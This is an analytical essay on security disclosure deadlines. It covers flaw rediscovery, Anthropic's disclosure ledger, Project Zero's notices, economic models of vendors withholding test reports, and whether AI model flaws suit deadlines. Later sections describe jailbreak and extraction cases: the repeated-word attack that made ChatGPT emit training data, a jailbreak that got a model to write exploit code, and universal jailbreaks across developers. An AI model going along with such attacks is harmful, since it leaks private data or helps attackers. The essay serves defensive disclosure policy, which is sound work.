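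The researcher Hyunwoo Kim found a flaw in the Linux kernel and agreed to an embargo of only five days with the companies and projects that distribute Linux, so that they could prepare patches together. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. Another team had published a different serious kernel flaw a week earlier, which may have led more people to search nearby code. Choosing a 30-day deadline over a 90-day one would make little difference for a flaw like Kim's, because others can publish it well before either deadline expires.

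Different finders using AI also discover the same flaws. *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, which Patrick Garrity wrote for the security company VulnCheck in June 2026, describes an OpenSSL flaw that a group called AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity also noticed several flaws that maintainers seemed to have patched before Anthropic's reports reached them. Anthropic wrote in November that it was seeing "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery". ITPro quotes this statement but gives no figure.

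In an April 2026 mailing list message hosted by Openwall (2026), a contributor worried that language models could become another way for details of embargoed flaws to leak. Maintainers were using the models to write fixes and advisories for these flaws. If the companies running the models trained them on what users typed, the models might later help someone else find the same flaws. The contributor asked whether short embargoes would help, and supposed that there must be some lag before this could happen, "but how much?" The message included no example of such a leak.

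Rediscovery has therefore almost certainly become more common, but these striking cases don't show how often it happens. Nobody has published an estimate comparable with those of 2017 for flaws that AI can find. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, cites the increased risk of rediscovery as a reason for Project Zero's shorter deadlines but does not measure it.

The size of the increase matters a lot. Suppose rediscovery raises the employers' losses from the secret payroll flaw from 0.1 a day to 0.4. If the vendor can't fix the flaw before day 180, the employers lose 72 without a deadline and 81 with a 90-day one. Rediscovery has already made secrecy less protective, so publication adds only 9 to their losses, compared with 36 (from 18 to 54) at the lower rate.

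The same change could make a deadline less necessary. If the vendor still bore a quarter of the losses, delay would now cost it 22 and the fast fix 13, so it would choose the fast fix even without a deadline. But this assumes that someone traces the thefts to the login page. If the employers blame their own staff for being tricked, the vendor pays nothing until the flaw becomes public, and the slow fix still looks cheaper.

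Rediscovery also affects the choice between a 90-day and a 30-day deadline. A vendor that meets whatever deadline it is given would fix the flaw 60 days earlier under the shorter one, which reduces the employers' losses by 6 at the old rate of loss and by 24 at the higher rate. If a vendor can't finish before day 180, the shorter deadline exposes the employers to public attack for 60 more days, which increases their losses by 24 at the old rate and by 6 at the higher rate. On these figures, cutting the deadline to 30 days is worthwhile only if at least 80% of vendors can meet it at the old rate, or at least 20% at the higher rate.

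### Five thousand reports to open-source projects

Volunteers are the vendors most likely to miss a deadline, and they have received many reports of flaws found by AI. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them. Anthropic knew of 629 that maintainers had patched, about 12% of those reported.

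The gap between that 12% and Project Zero's 95.5% does not show that deadlines fail with volunteers, because the two figures measure different things. Project Zero's figure is the share of flaws for which vendors had released a patch by the time the team published. Anthropic's is the share that had a patch on one particular day, and its total includes flaws reported only that week. If a project received a new report every morning and repaired each flaw on the 29th day after it was reported, about 28 flaws would be unpatched at any time, even though the project never missed a 30-day deadline.

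Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request, and it says some of these may describe flaws that don't exist. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they counted as valid both duplicates and flaws that a maintainer would decline to fix, neither of which would lead to a new patch.

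The maintainers also have fewer people to do the work. Project Zero reports mainly to large companies such as Apple and Microsoft, which pay security teams, while many open-source projects depend on a few people working in their spare time. But Anthropic's list also includes ClamAV, an antivirus program run by the networking company Cisco. Anthropic's totals don't allow a fair comparison, which would follow flaws of similar severity for the same number of days and separate paid maintainers from volunteers.

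The totals on Anthropic's dashboard show how much work has reached maintainers. Anthropic's earlier policy promised to "pace our submissions to what maintainers can actually absorb". Yet *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell between October and November because Anthropic had discovered that many reported findings were duplicates of its other findings. Maintainers had presumably spent time on those duplicates too.

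The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic had passed 1,862 of them to maintainers. Some of the rest are duplicates, but Anthropic says it is holding back many real flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them. A disclosure deadline doesn't help with these, because it starts only when the finder reports the flaw. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through its list of 23,019 possible flaws at its pace so far. By November the list had grown to 37,966, most of them unreviewed. Another finder or an attacker may discover some of these flaws before the maintainers hear about them.

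Anthropic has been lenient with maintainers who ran out of time. Garrity found ten flaws that had passed the company's 90-day deadline in June without being published, and another 168 that would pass it within 30 days. Anthropic's policy allowed an extra 14 days if a maintainer was making progress, and longer in exceptional cases. In November, Anthropic granted an extra 30 days for overdue high- and critical-severity flaws, after which it would publish them on its dashboard, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

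Extending the deadline was probably better for users than publishing everything on day 90. A maintainer with forty reports and a full-time job elsewhere may be unable to finish in time, like the payroll vendor that couldn't finish before day 180. But maintainers can now see that Anthropic extends its deadline, and some who could fix flaws sooner may decide not to. Anthropic could have reduced that problem by saying in advance which projects would get more time and how much.

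### Objections to the 30-day deadline

Before announcing its new schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most flaws. Their main worry, according to Help Net Security, was that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving how they fix them. Cutting the deadline in stages avoids a sudden change, but it doesn't help a vendor that still can't repair its product within 30 days in 2028.

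Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that some vendors also warned a harsh deadline could make others stop trying. A company that misses the date still has a reason to keep going, since its customers lose more each day until it releases a patch. But a volunteer can quit the project, and then nobody will fix that flaw or later ones.

Vendors complain that they have to put Project Zero's reports ahead of more dangerous ones. The team accepts that some vendors have favoured its reports over others without a deadline, but it hopes that as more finders set deadlines, vendors will rank flaws by their overall impact and hire enough people to fix all the important ones. That may work for Microsoft, but it is less likely to work for a volunteer. If she receives twenty reports on the same day, each with a 30-day deadline, and each repair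 takes two days, she can finish only fifteen in time, even if she does nothing else all month. The finders will publish the other five, and because the deadlines are all the same, she can't use them to choose which five to leave.

According to ITPro, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that under this pressure, "eventually, the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up." Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had taken less than 30 days to fix every flaw Project Zero reported to them in 2026, except for one that took 31.

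Her reply is good evidence that volunteers can fix a serious, well-documented flaw within a month. But she didn't say how many flaws that was, and volunteers may have managed it by putting Project Zero's reports ahead of everyone else's, which is what the vendors were complaining about. Hutchins was worried about the combined load from all finders, and Josh Bressers of VulnCheck shares that worry. His company counted 100,000 new flaws in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, and he says security teams are "well past the point of being able to 'patch faster'". VulnCheck sells help deciding which flaws to fix first, so it benefits if people believe him, but Anthropic's figures suggest he is right about many open-source projects.

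Ivan Milenkovic of Qualys, another security company, called the vendors' objection fair but said that "the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline". He is right that a longer embargo doesn't stop attackers from searching. But whether it is safer depends partly on how many attackers would find the flaw during the extra weeks, compared with how many would learn of it from the finder's report, and for most flaws there is no good estimate of either number.

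A finder can set a deadline and also help with the repair. Anthropic says it will keep sending maintainers guidance with each report and, where possible, a patch or a temporary protection. It will also aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30. Maintainers still have to check a patch that a model wrote, since a bad repair to an encryption library could expose everyone who uses it. But checking a patch usually takes less time than writing one, so this help may get more flaws fixed than a deadline does when the maintainers are volunteers with little to gain from meeting it.

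## What outsiders can infer when a report is withheld

A disclosure deadline has no effect on a report that only the client may publish. If the payroll vendor pays for a penetration test and keeps the result to itself, the four hundred employers don't see it. Economists have worked out when such secrecy does buyers little harm, and it requires buyers to know more than the employers usually do. The defence of the arrangement is that sensible buyers will assume the worst of a vendor that shows them no report, so the vendor would gain nothing by withholding a bad one.

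### Why silence should expose a bad vendor

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller may not lie but can say as little as he likes, and buyers know he has counted the apples. If he says nothing, they can conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. Grossman asked whether laws that force sellers to disclose add anything to laws against lying, and concluded that, under these conditions, a seller can't mislead rational buyers by keeping quiet.

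Suppose a thousand payroll vendors each hold a security report that gives their product a true score between 0 and 1. The scores are spread evenly, and buyers pay according to the score they expect. If no vendor published, buyers would expect 0.5, so every vendor above 0.5 would do better by publishing. Buyers would then know that the remaining vendors score between 0 and 0.5, and would expect 0.25 from them. Vendors between 0.25 and 0.5 would now publish too, lowering the estimate for the rest to 0.125, and this would continue until every vendor with a score above zero had published. Economists call this process unravelling.

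Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them. He noted that the result assumes buyers can detect concealment, meaning they can check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". He suggested studying the case where buyers can't check how much the salesman knows, but didn't analyze it himself.

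### How untested vendors give cover to bad ones

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the company earns. His answer, as Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, was that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has any information. Similarly, a payroll vendor that publishes no security report might be hiding a terrible one or might never have hired a tester. Buyers have to judge both cases alike, so they rate the vendor with the terrible report higher than it deserves.

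The size of this advantage depends on how many vendors hold a report. Let p be the share that do, and let t be the score that buyers expect from a silent vendor. A vendor with a report publishes it if its score is above t and hides it if the score is below t, so t is also the cut-off for publishing.

The silent vendors include a share 1 − p of all vendors that have no report and score 0.5 on average. They also include a share p × t that have a report below the cut-off. These score t/2 on average, because their scores are spread evenly between 0 and t. The buyers' estimate has to equal the average for all the silent vendors together:

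t = [(1 − p) × ½ + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying both sides by the bottom of the fraction, doubling everything and collecting the terms gives:

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

This quadratic equation has one positive solution:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

The table applies the formula to a thousand vendors.

| Share with a report (p) | Cut-off (t) | Vendors with no report | Vendors hiding a report | Vendors publishing |
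|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 500 | 207 | 293 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 100 | 216 | 684 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

When half the vendors hold reports, those scoring below 0.41 stay silent. Buyers lower their estimate of a silent vendor's score from 0.5 to 0.41, and on average they pay the right price. But they still treat a vendor that scored 0.1 as a 0.41, and the 207 vendors hiding reports together gain exactly what the 500 untested ones lose. An employer choosing a silent vendor can't tell whether it is untested or hiding a report.

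The vendor that scored 0.1 also has little reason to improve, because if it spent money on repairs and reached 0.3, buyers would still estimate 0.41. More testing helps, since the share of reports that vendors hide falls from 41% to 9% as p rises from 50% to 99%. But the reports still hidden describe the worst products, which employers most need to know about.

Vendors may withhold their reports even if everyone knows that every vendor has one. In a 1983 model by Verrecchia, which Smith also sets out, publishing costs the firm something. If it costs 0.1 on the same scale, vendors that score below 0.2 stay silent, because buyers expect 0.1 from silent vendors and a vendor with 0.2 would have only 0.1 left after paying to publish. If the cost is 0.5 or more, nobody publishes and buyers learn nothing from silence. Publishing a security report can hurt a vendor in a similar way because attackers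 read it too, so a vendor with a decent report may have an honest reason to keep it private. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) considers another possibility, that a firm stays silent because it doesn't know what its audience wants to hear.

All these models assume that buyers reason correctly, and many people don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which some players held information and others had to guess it. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. The employers get almost no feedback, because they usually learn that a vendor withheld a report only after a breach or a lawsuit, if at all. Vendors can therefore probably hide more than the formula suggests. If buyers ignored silence altogether,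 every vendor below 0.5 could profitably hide its report.

### When clients can hide a rating

Dye's model takes as given that some firms have information and others don't, but a vendor chooses whether to hire a tester. In *The ownership of ratings*, Faure-Grimaud, Peyrache and Quesada (2009) studied firms that make this choice and can then keep the result private. They found that clients hide ratings only if they were unsure of their own quality when commissioning them and outsiders can't see that they commissioned them.

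The 2007 working paper by Faure-Grimaud and colleagues uses the example of Standard & Poor's, the rating agency, which in 2003 began rating how well American companies were governed. According to the paper, a company could keep its rating private, and the agency promised not to reveal who had asked for one. The agency said that most companies did not publish their ratings.

If outsiders can see that a vendor has hired a rater, they know a silent vendor is hiding something, and unravelling starts again. A vendor that already knows its quality won't pay for a rating it would only hide. In the researchers' model, this remains true even if the rater makes mistakes.

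When raters compete, a vendor benefits from hiding a rating only if its estimate of the score could be wrong by more than the rating costs. Suppose a vendor expects to score 0.2, the rating costs 0.1, and buyers expect 0.1 from a silent vendor, so the rating is only just worth buying. If the vendor's estimate can be off by at most 0.05, the worst possible score is 0.15, which it would publish. If the estimate can be off by 0.15, the score could be 0.05, which the vendor would withhold because buyers expect 0.1 if it stays silent.

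Competition between raters also leads to less disclosure in this model. In the working paper's main example, a single rater profits by rating every firm, so a bad firm can't hide among unrated ones. Competing raters can't afford to rate firms at a loss, so some firms go unrated.

Penetration testing seems to meet both conditions. A vendor hires a tester because it doesn't know what she will find, and the contract often forbids either side from mentioning the job without the other's approval. Many testing companies also compete for the work. On this theory, some clients will withhold their reports and benefit from doing so.

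Silence is even harder to interpret when the withheld report is a penetration test rather than a rating. Buyers can compare one rating with another, but a penetration test produces a list of flaws, found in the systems that the client allowed the tester to attack and in the time it paid for. Buyers would struggle to say whether forty flaws found in six weeks are worse than two found in one week, especially if the vendor has since fixed all forty.

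A clean report may only mean that the test was weak, which is a bigger problem for the unravelling argument. That argument assumes that good vendors publish reports bad vendors can't match, so buyers come to suspect any vendor that publishes nothing. If a bad vendor can get a clean report by restricting the test, a good vendor's clean report no longer sets it apart, and buyers have less reason for that suspicion.

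Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst fact he mentions. A customer who receives one page of a long report, or one report out of several, should be just as suspicious, but she has to know that the rest exists.

### Announcing that a test took place

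The obvious remedy is a public notice that a test is taking place, without the findings. It could name the vendor, the tester, the product, the scope and the number of days of testing. The vendor would have to publish it when hiring the tester, since a vendor that could wait for the results would announce only the good ones. Employers could then distinguish a vendor that had never had a test from one that had but wouldn't discuss it, and they could ask to read the report in confidence. The notice would be of little use to attackers because it wouldn't show whether the tester had found anything.

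Public notice that a rating exists puts pressure on a vendor to release it only if buyers treat withholding it as a bad sign. In theory, they do, and notice is enough to get the rating released. The voting machines are a reason to expect notice to be less effective in practice, since counties knew that the laboratories had written reports but bought the machines without seeing them.

A notice that did work could also discourage testing. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that, when raters compete, requiring every rating to be published would either reduce the number of firms seeking one or leave it unchanged. Public notice would presumably have a similar effect if it made bad reports harder to hide. But employers could also see which vendors had never had a test, which would give those vendors a reason to buy one.

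Punishing vendors that hide reports could lead them to disclose less. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, modelled an asset seller who must pay damages if buyers later discover that he withheld an estimate of the asset's value. He found that the seller disclosed less often when the damages were higher or he was more likely to be caught. One likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a seller who discloses nothing. Dye modelled asset sales rather than security tests, so his result is only a warning about such penalties.

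### What Project Zero announces

Google's Project Zero has similarly published early notices of flaws since July 2025. Each notice lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the disclosure deadline.

Google Project Zero's list (2026), updated on 3 November, contained 44 flaws still within their deadlines, 33 of them reported to Apple. Each entry is good evidence that the vendor had the report by a certain date, so the vendor can't plausibly claim later that it has only just heard about the flaw. Anyone can also see when a vendor misses a deadline.

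An entry doesn't give the flaw's severity or what users should switch off. The totals also depend on where the team looked, so Apple's 33 entries don't show that its software is worse than that of a vendor nobody has examined. The list has a column for the date the first known user's device received the fix, but it reads "Unknown" for most of the fixed flaws.

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the extra pressure on vendors but worried that notices without a severity rating could cause unnecessary panic. He also objected that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader replied that half the flaws then listed were in Google's own products, although by November 2026 only three of the 44 were. Willis hoped that people no longer found the mere existence of a flaw surprising or alarming.

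Another objection is that the notice itself helps attackers. Willis denied this, calling the notices "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", because the team withholds anything it believes would materially help someone find the flaw. But 25 of the Apple entries name "Image Codecs", the code that reads and writes picture files. An attacker can infer that a skilled team recently found many flaws there and that Apple hasn't fixed them yet. Attackers already knew that this kind of code was worth searching, so for Apple the list probably adds little. A notice about a small payroll program could help them more, because the program may have only a few places to look, and an attacker with an AI model could search them all in an afternoon. Neither Willis nor Schneier offers evidence of how often attackers use such notices, but a finder could reduce the risk by naming small products less precisely.

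### What Anthropic's hashes prove

Anthropic uses a method based on hash functions that gives attackers almost no information. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, changing one comma produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string. Someone can therefore publish the hash of a secret document today and release the document next year, and anyone can then hash the document and compare the results to check that it hasn't changed.

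On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public ledger held 7,349 hashes, each computed from the details of a flaw that the company had reported or planned to report. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer, an entry shows only the hash and a date. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the status, severity ratings and discovery date. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the hash stays on the ledger, marked as withdrawn, so the company can't quietly drop an entry that people have already seen.

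A matching hash proves that Anthropic had written that exact text by the time the hash appeared in public. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real or that the maintainer received a report. The date beside the hash is weaker evidence, because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed the hash. An outsider who wants proof of the date needs a saved copy of the ledger from that time. The hash also can't show that the ledger lists everything Anthropic's models have found, and the company leaves out findings it doesn't plan to report.

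Hashes are also not immediately useful to people running the affected software. An employer that reads Project Zero's list can at least ask its payroll vendor about an entry, but it can't tell from a hash whether the flaw is in payroll software or a video player.

For a client-owned assessment, the two methods would work better together. The tester could announce the job when the vendor hires her and publish a hash of her report when she delivers it. A customer who later persuaded the vendor to share the report could check that nobody had changed it since delivery. The check would not detect earlier changes, such as a lawyer having the tester tone down her draft.

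## Whether flaws in AI models can be fixed by a deadline

A disclosure deadline can press a developer to repair a flaw, but some flaws in AI models may have no complete repair. A researcher who gives the payroll vendor 90 days assumes that the flaw is definite enough for the vendor to reproduce it and later check that it is gone. The researcher also assumes that one vendor is responsible for the flaw and can fix it in that time, and that the details will be of little use to attackers once users have the fix.

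All four are true of the payroll login, and usually of a software bug in an AI product, such as one that makes a chat service's website show one customer another's conversations. For each of the other kinds of AI flaw, at least one of the four is false.

| Assumption | Software bug in an AI product | Jailbreak | Harmful or unreliable behaviour | Undeclared dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
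| The flaw is definite | Yes | May work only on some attempts | Appears in some runs, and people may dispute that it is a flaw | Depends on how thoroughly the evaluator tests |
| One vendor is responsible | Usually | Often several developers | The developer, or the company using the model | Usually one developer, until others catch up |
| A fix is possible in time | Usually | For a known method, usually; for all methods, probably not | Sometimes | The developer can restrict access more easily than remove the capability |
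| Details become harmless after the fix | Mostly | Only if every affected model has the fix | They were seldom dangerous | Often not |

### When a flaw appears only some of the time

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. Suppose the hospital's model doubles a drug dose in one of every 200 summaries. A developer that runs the reported case 100 times has a 61% chance of seeing no error (0.995^100 ≈ 0.61), and could honestly reply that it can't reproduce the flaw. The developer would need about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

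Checking the repair is just as hard. If retraining cuts the error rate to one in 2,000, a hospital that produces 10,000 summaries a day will get five wrong doses a day instead of 50. The developer and the finder could disagree about whether that meets the deadline. The finder can avoid some of this argument by stating at the start how often the error occurred, in how many runs, and what rate she would accept as a fix. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, recommends giving a confidence interval with almost every result. For example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions.

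The two sides may also disagree about whether the behaviour is a flaw. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the purpose and limits that a model's designers set for it. They propose an adjudication process to decide which reports are valid. Unlike most definitions of a vulnerability, theirs covers the doubled dose, but it relies on the developer's description of the model's purpose. If that description is vague, the adjudicator has little to judge by.

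### What AI vendors agree to fix

Many AI vendors haven't said whether they want such reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies with substantial AI products, drawn from lists kept by the research firm Gartner. They looked for disclosure policies on company websites, bounty platforms and search engines, and found 168. They then searched these for AI terms and sorted the relevant passages by theme. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely, and one of them coded the rest.

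They found no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind at 96 of the companies (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Those 48 were much more willing to accept reports of familiar security problems than reports of what users might get the model to write.

| Type of flaw | Policies that include it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user should not see | 9 | 0 |
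| Copying the model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight wanted more evidence of a security impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said the results could not be reproduced reliably. Two, including OpenAI, said they could not patch the problem directly. Google argued that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks entirely might be impossible.

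Google's point about the user's own session is a reasonable ground for ignoring a jailbreak that only makes a chatbot insult the user, but a poor one for ignoring a jailbreak that helps him poison other people. The argument that prevention is impossible is stronger, but it applies to preventing every jailbreak, and a finder usually reports one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both work on testing AI safeguards, and Gleave's non-profit, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers. They therefore know the subject well but also have an interest in developers taking more reports.

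Policies don't show everything a vendor does. Piao and colleagues point out that a company whose policy never mentions AI may still accept a report about an AI flaw, as the coding-tool company Cursor has done. They also couldn't see private bounties or internal testing. Their data end in August 2025, and Anthropic has since opened a public channel for reporting jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking.

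A finder can set a deadline even if the vendor excludes the flaw. Project Zero used to publish at once when a vendor dismissed a report, but a finder can't always do that safely. If a developer dismisses a jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon, publishing it immediately would endanger people who had no part in the decision.

### What a developer can change, and how fast

A developer that accepts a report of a jailbreak can add a filter or retrain the model. The filter is often a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. A developer can train one fairly quickly, but it may only catch requests similar to those it was trained on. Retraining can change how the model itself responds, but it takes longer, and the developer then has to check that the model hasn't become worse at something else. Researchers at CSET,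 a Georgetown University think tank, found that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix them only partly and can be expensive or reduce performance.

AI developers can, however, deliver a fix to users faster than the payroll vendor can. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the model for all its users at once, although a bad fix would also reach all of them. This removes the patch gap and the main argument for keeping details private after a fix. A deadline for a hosted model could therefore be shorter than one for software on four hundred employers' machines, provided a fix exists.

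### Ninety days for ChatGPT

On 11 July 2023, a researcher at Google DeepMind noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when asked to repeat a word over and over. His team didn't understand why until 31 July, when it found that long passages of the output matched a public dataset of internet text. ChatGPT was reproducing parts of its training data, including a real person's email address and phone number. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report recovering more than 10,000 passages for about $200.

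The researchers sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August, discussed the attack with the company, and published on 28 November, exactly 90 days later. By then OpenAI seemed to have blocked the request. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that a journalist could not repeat the attack and that OpenAI did not immediately comment. But according to The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, a reporter still got a result from a version of the model in Microsoft's cloud. Even a developer that hosts its own model may not control every place where others run it.

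The researchers apparently published their full method after the 90 days. Their web page, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, gives the request they used, and the paper includes 100 of the longest passages they recovered. They thought that publishing was now safe and that other developers needed the warning.

The deadline suited this flaw fairly well. The researchers knew of no other commercial model on which the attack worked, so one company could deal with it. The request was also easy to recognise and block. However, the embargo concealed less than it seemed to, because several other people had found the same odd behaviour by early August, before OpenAI received the draft, though they hadn't realised that the text was training data.

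OpenAI could block the request without fixing the flaws behind it. The researchers compare this to a website that lets attackers send commands to its database. A filter that rejects one well-known command stops one attack, but an attacker can write the command differently. ChatGPT had memorised part of its training data, and an unusual request could make it stop answering normally. The researchers considered both problems much harder to fix than a single request is to block, and a request that looked nothing like theirs might also exploit them. The 90 days gave OpenAI time to block one method, but publication was safe only as long as nobody used the published findings to find another.

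### Eighteen days for Fable 5

A more recent case moved much faster, without a disclosure deadline. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

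The suspension showed how much control a developer has over a hosted model. The programmer Willison (2026) was sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and received a reply just before 6:58 pm Pacific time and an error message at 6:59.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the method Amazon had reported. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained access the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

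Anthropic says the classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts got through and each had the same independent chance, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. The company says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker, and it also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, which should catch some people who keep trying. The classifier now rejects ordinary programmers' harmless requests more often, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also reports.

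Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to reach that conclusion, but it also says that government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and found them very strong.

Each developer blocked one method within three months, and Anthropic did it in under three weeks, with the government watching and its product switched off. Neither company made its model immune to jailbreaks. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). A developer can therefore probably meet a finder's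 deadline for blocking her particular method, but probably no deadline would be long enough for it to stop jailbreaks altogether.

### One weakness, several developers

Developers train and safeguard their models in similar ways, so an attack that works on one model may work on others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that tested four leading models. In two of the models, it found dozens or even hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request. These jailbreaks combined simple techniques that anyone could look up.

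Developers also sell their models to other companies, which build products on them. If a shopping assistant gives dangerous advice, the shop may not be able to change the model, and the customer may not know whose model it is. Piao and colleagues suggest that companies like the shop either forward reports to the model's developer or tell finders which developer to contact.

A nondisclosure agreement may also keep a finder from warning everyone who needs to know. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only if the finder signs such an agreement. The agreements don't clearly let finders tell another developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer channel for hacking-related jailbreaks requires no nondisclosure agreement and expressly allows finders to warn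 other developers. They may also publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. But the channel pays nothing and covers only Fable 5.

Other developers gave finders less support. Barton-Cooper emailed Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google lets users flag a bad answer inside its products, but offers no place there to describe the method that produced it.

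If a model's weights are public, its developer can't fix a flaw in every copy by a deadline. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computer. The developer can release a safer version but can't make anyone delete the old one. Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 30 million distinct memorised sequences from GPT-Neo 6B, whose weights are public, and sent drafts of their paper to the developers of the public models they studied. Those developers could prepare for the publicity and train their next models differently, but they couldn't remove the memorised text from copies people had already downloaded.

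Honest users of such a model can still protect themselves, but only if someone tells them about the weakness. A hospital that runs one could add its own filter, much as an employer could switch off remote login before the payroll patch arrived.

### Publishing the result without the method

Suppose a researcher finds a general way of phrasing requests that makes models from three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, explain how to break into a company's network. It works in about 40% of attempts. She tells all three on the same day and gives them 90 days to fix it. Alder hosts its own model and blocks the method for all its customers on day ten. Birch also hosts its model, but replies that jailbreaks are out of scope. Cedar has released its model's weights, so it can improve the next version but can't fix the copies that thousands of people already have.

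All three models have the same weakness, so describing the method to let people check Alder's fix also gives attackers a way into Birch's model. If the flaws were separate, she could publish Alder's soon after day ten and Birch's on day 90. For the old copies of Cedar's model, waiting beyond day 90 won't make the method any safer to publish.

However, she doesn't have to publish everything together. She can report that one method got past several developers' safeguards, how often it worked, and what kind of help the models then gave. She can decide separately whether to name the affected models and whether to release the wording that makes the method work.

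| What she publishes | What it lets people do | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| The result | Customers can stop relying on safeguards alone | Little, beyond knowing that such a method exists |
| The result and the affected models | Birch's customers can complain, leave or add a filter; Cedar's users can install the new version | A shorter list of models to attack |
| The result, the models and the method | Outsiders can check Alder's fix and test other models | A method that works on Birch's model and old copies of Cedar's |

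Publishing the result and the names on day 90 would keep much of the pressure on Birch without giving attackers the wording. Some pressure would be lost, because part of a deadline's force comes from the harm users suffer once attackers can read the details. Birch would face embarrassment but no sudden wave of attacks, and a company with few security-conscious customers might tolerate the embarrassment.

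Withholding the method also makes her claim harder to check. Alder could say that it had fixed the problem, and nobody outside the company could test this. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada suggests giving three audiences different amounts of detail. The public receives enough to understand the result but nothing that would help someone misuse the model. Trusted bodies, such as governments and networks of official evaluators, can receive more sensitive information under suitable controls. The developer may need everything, including how to reproduce the flaw. In the example, a body such as the AI Security Institute could try the method on all three models and publicly confirm the success rates.

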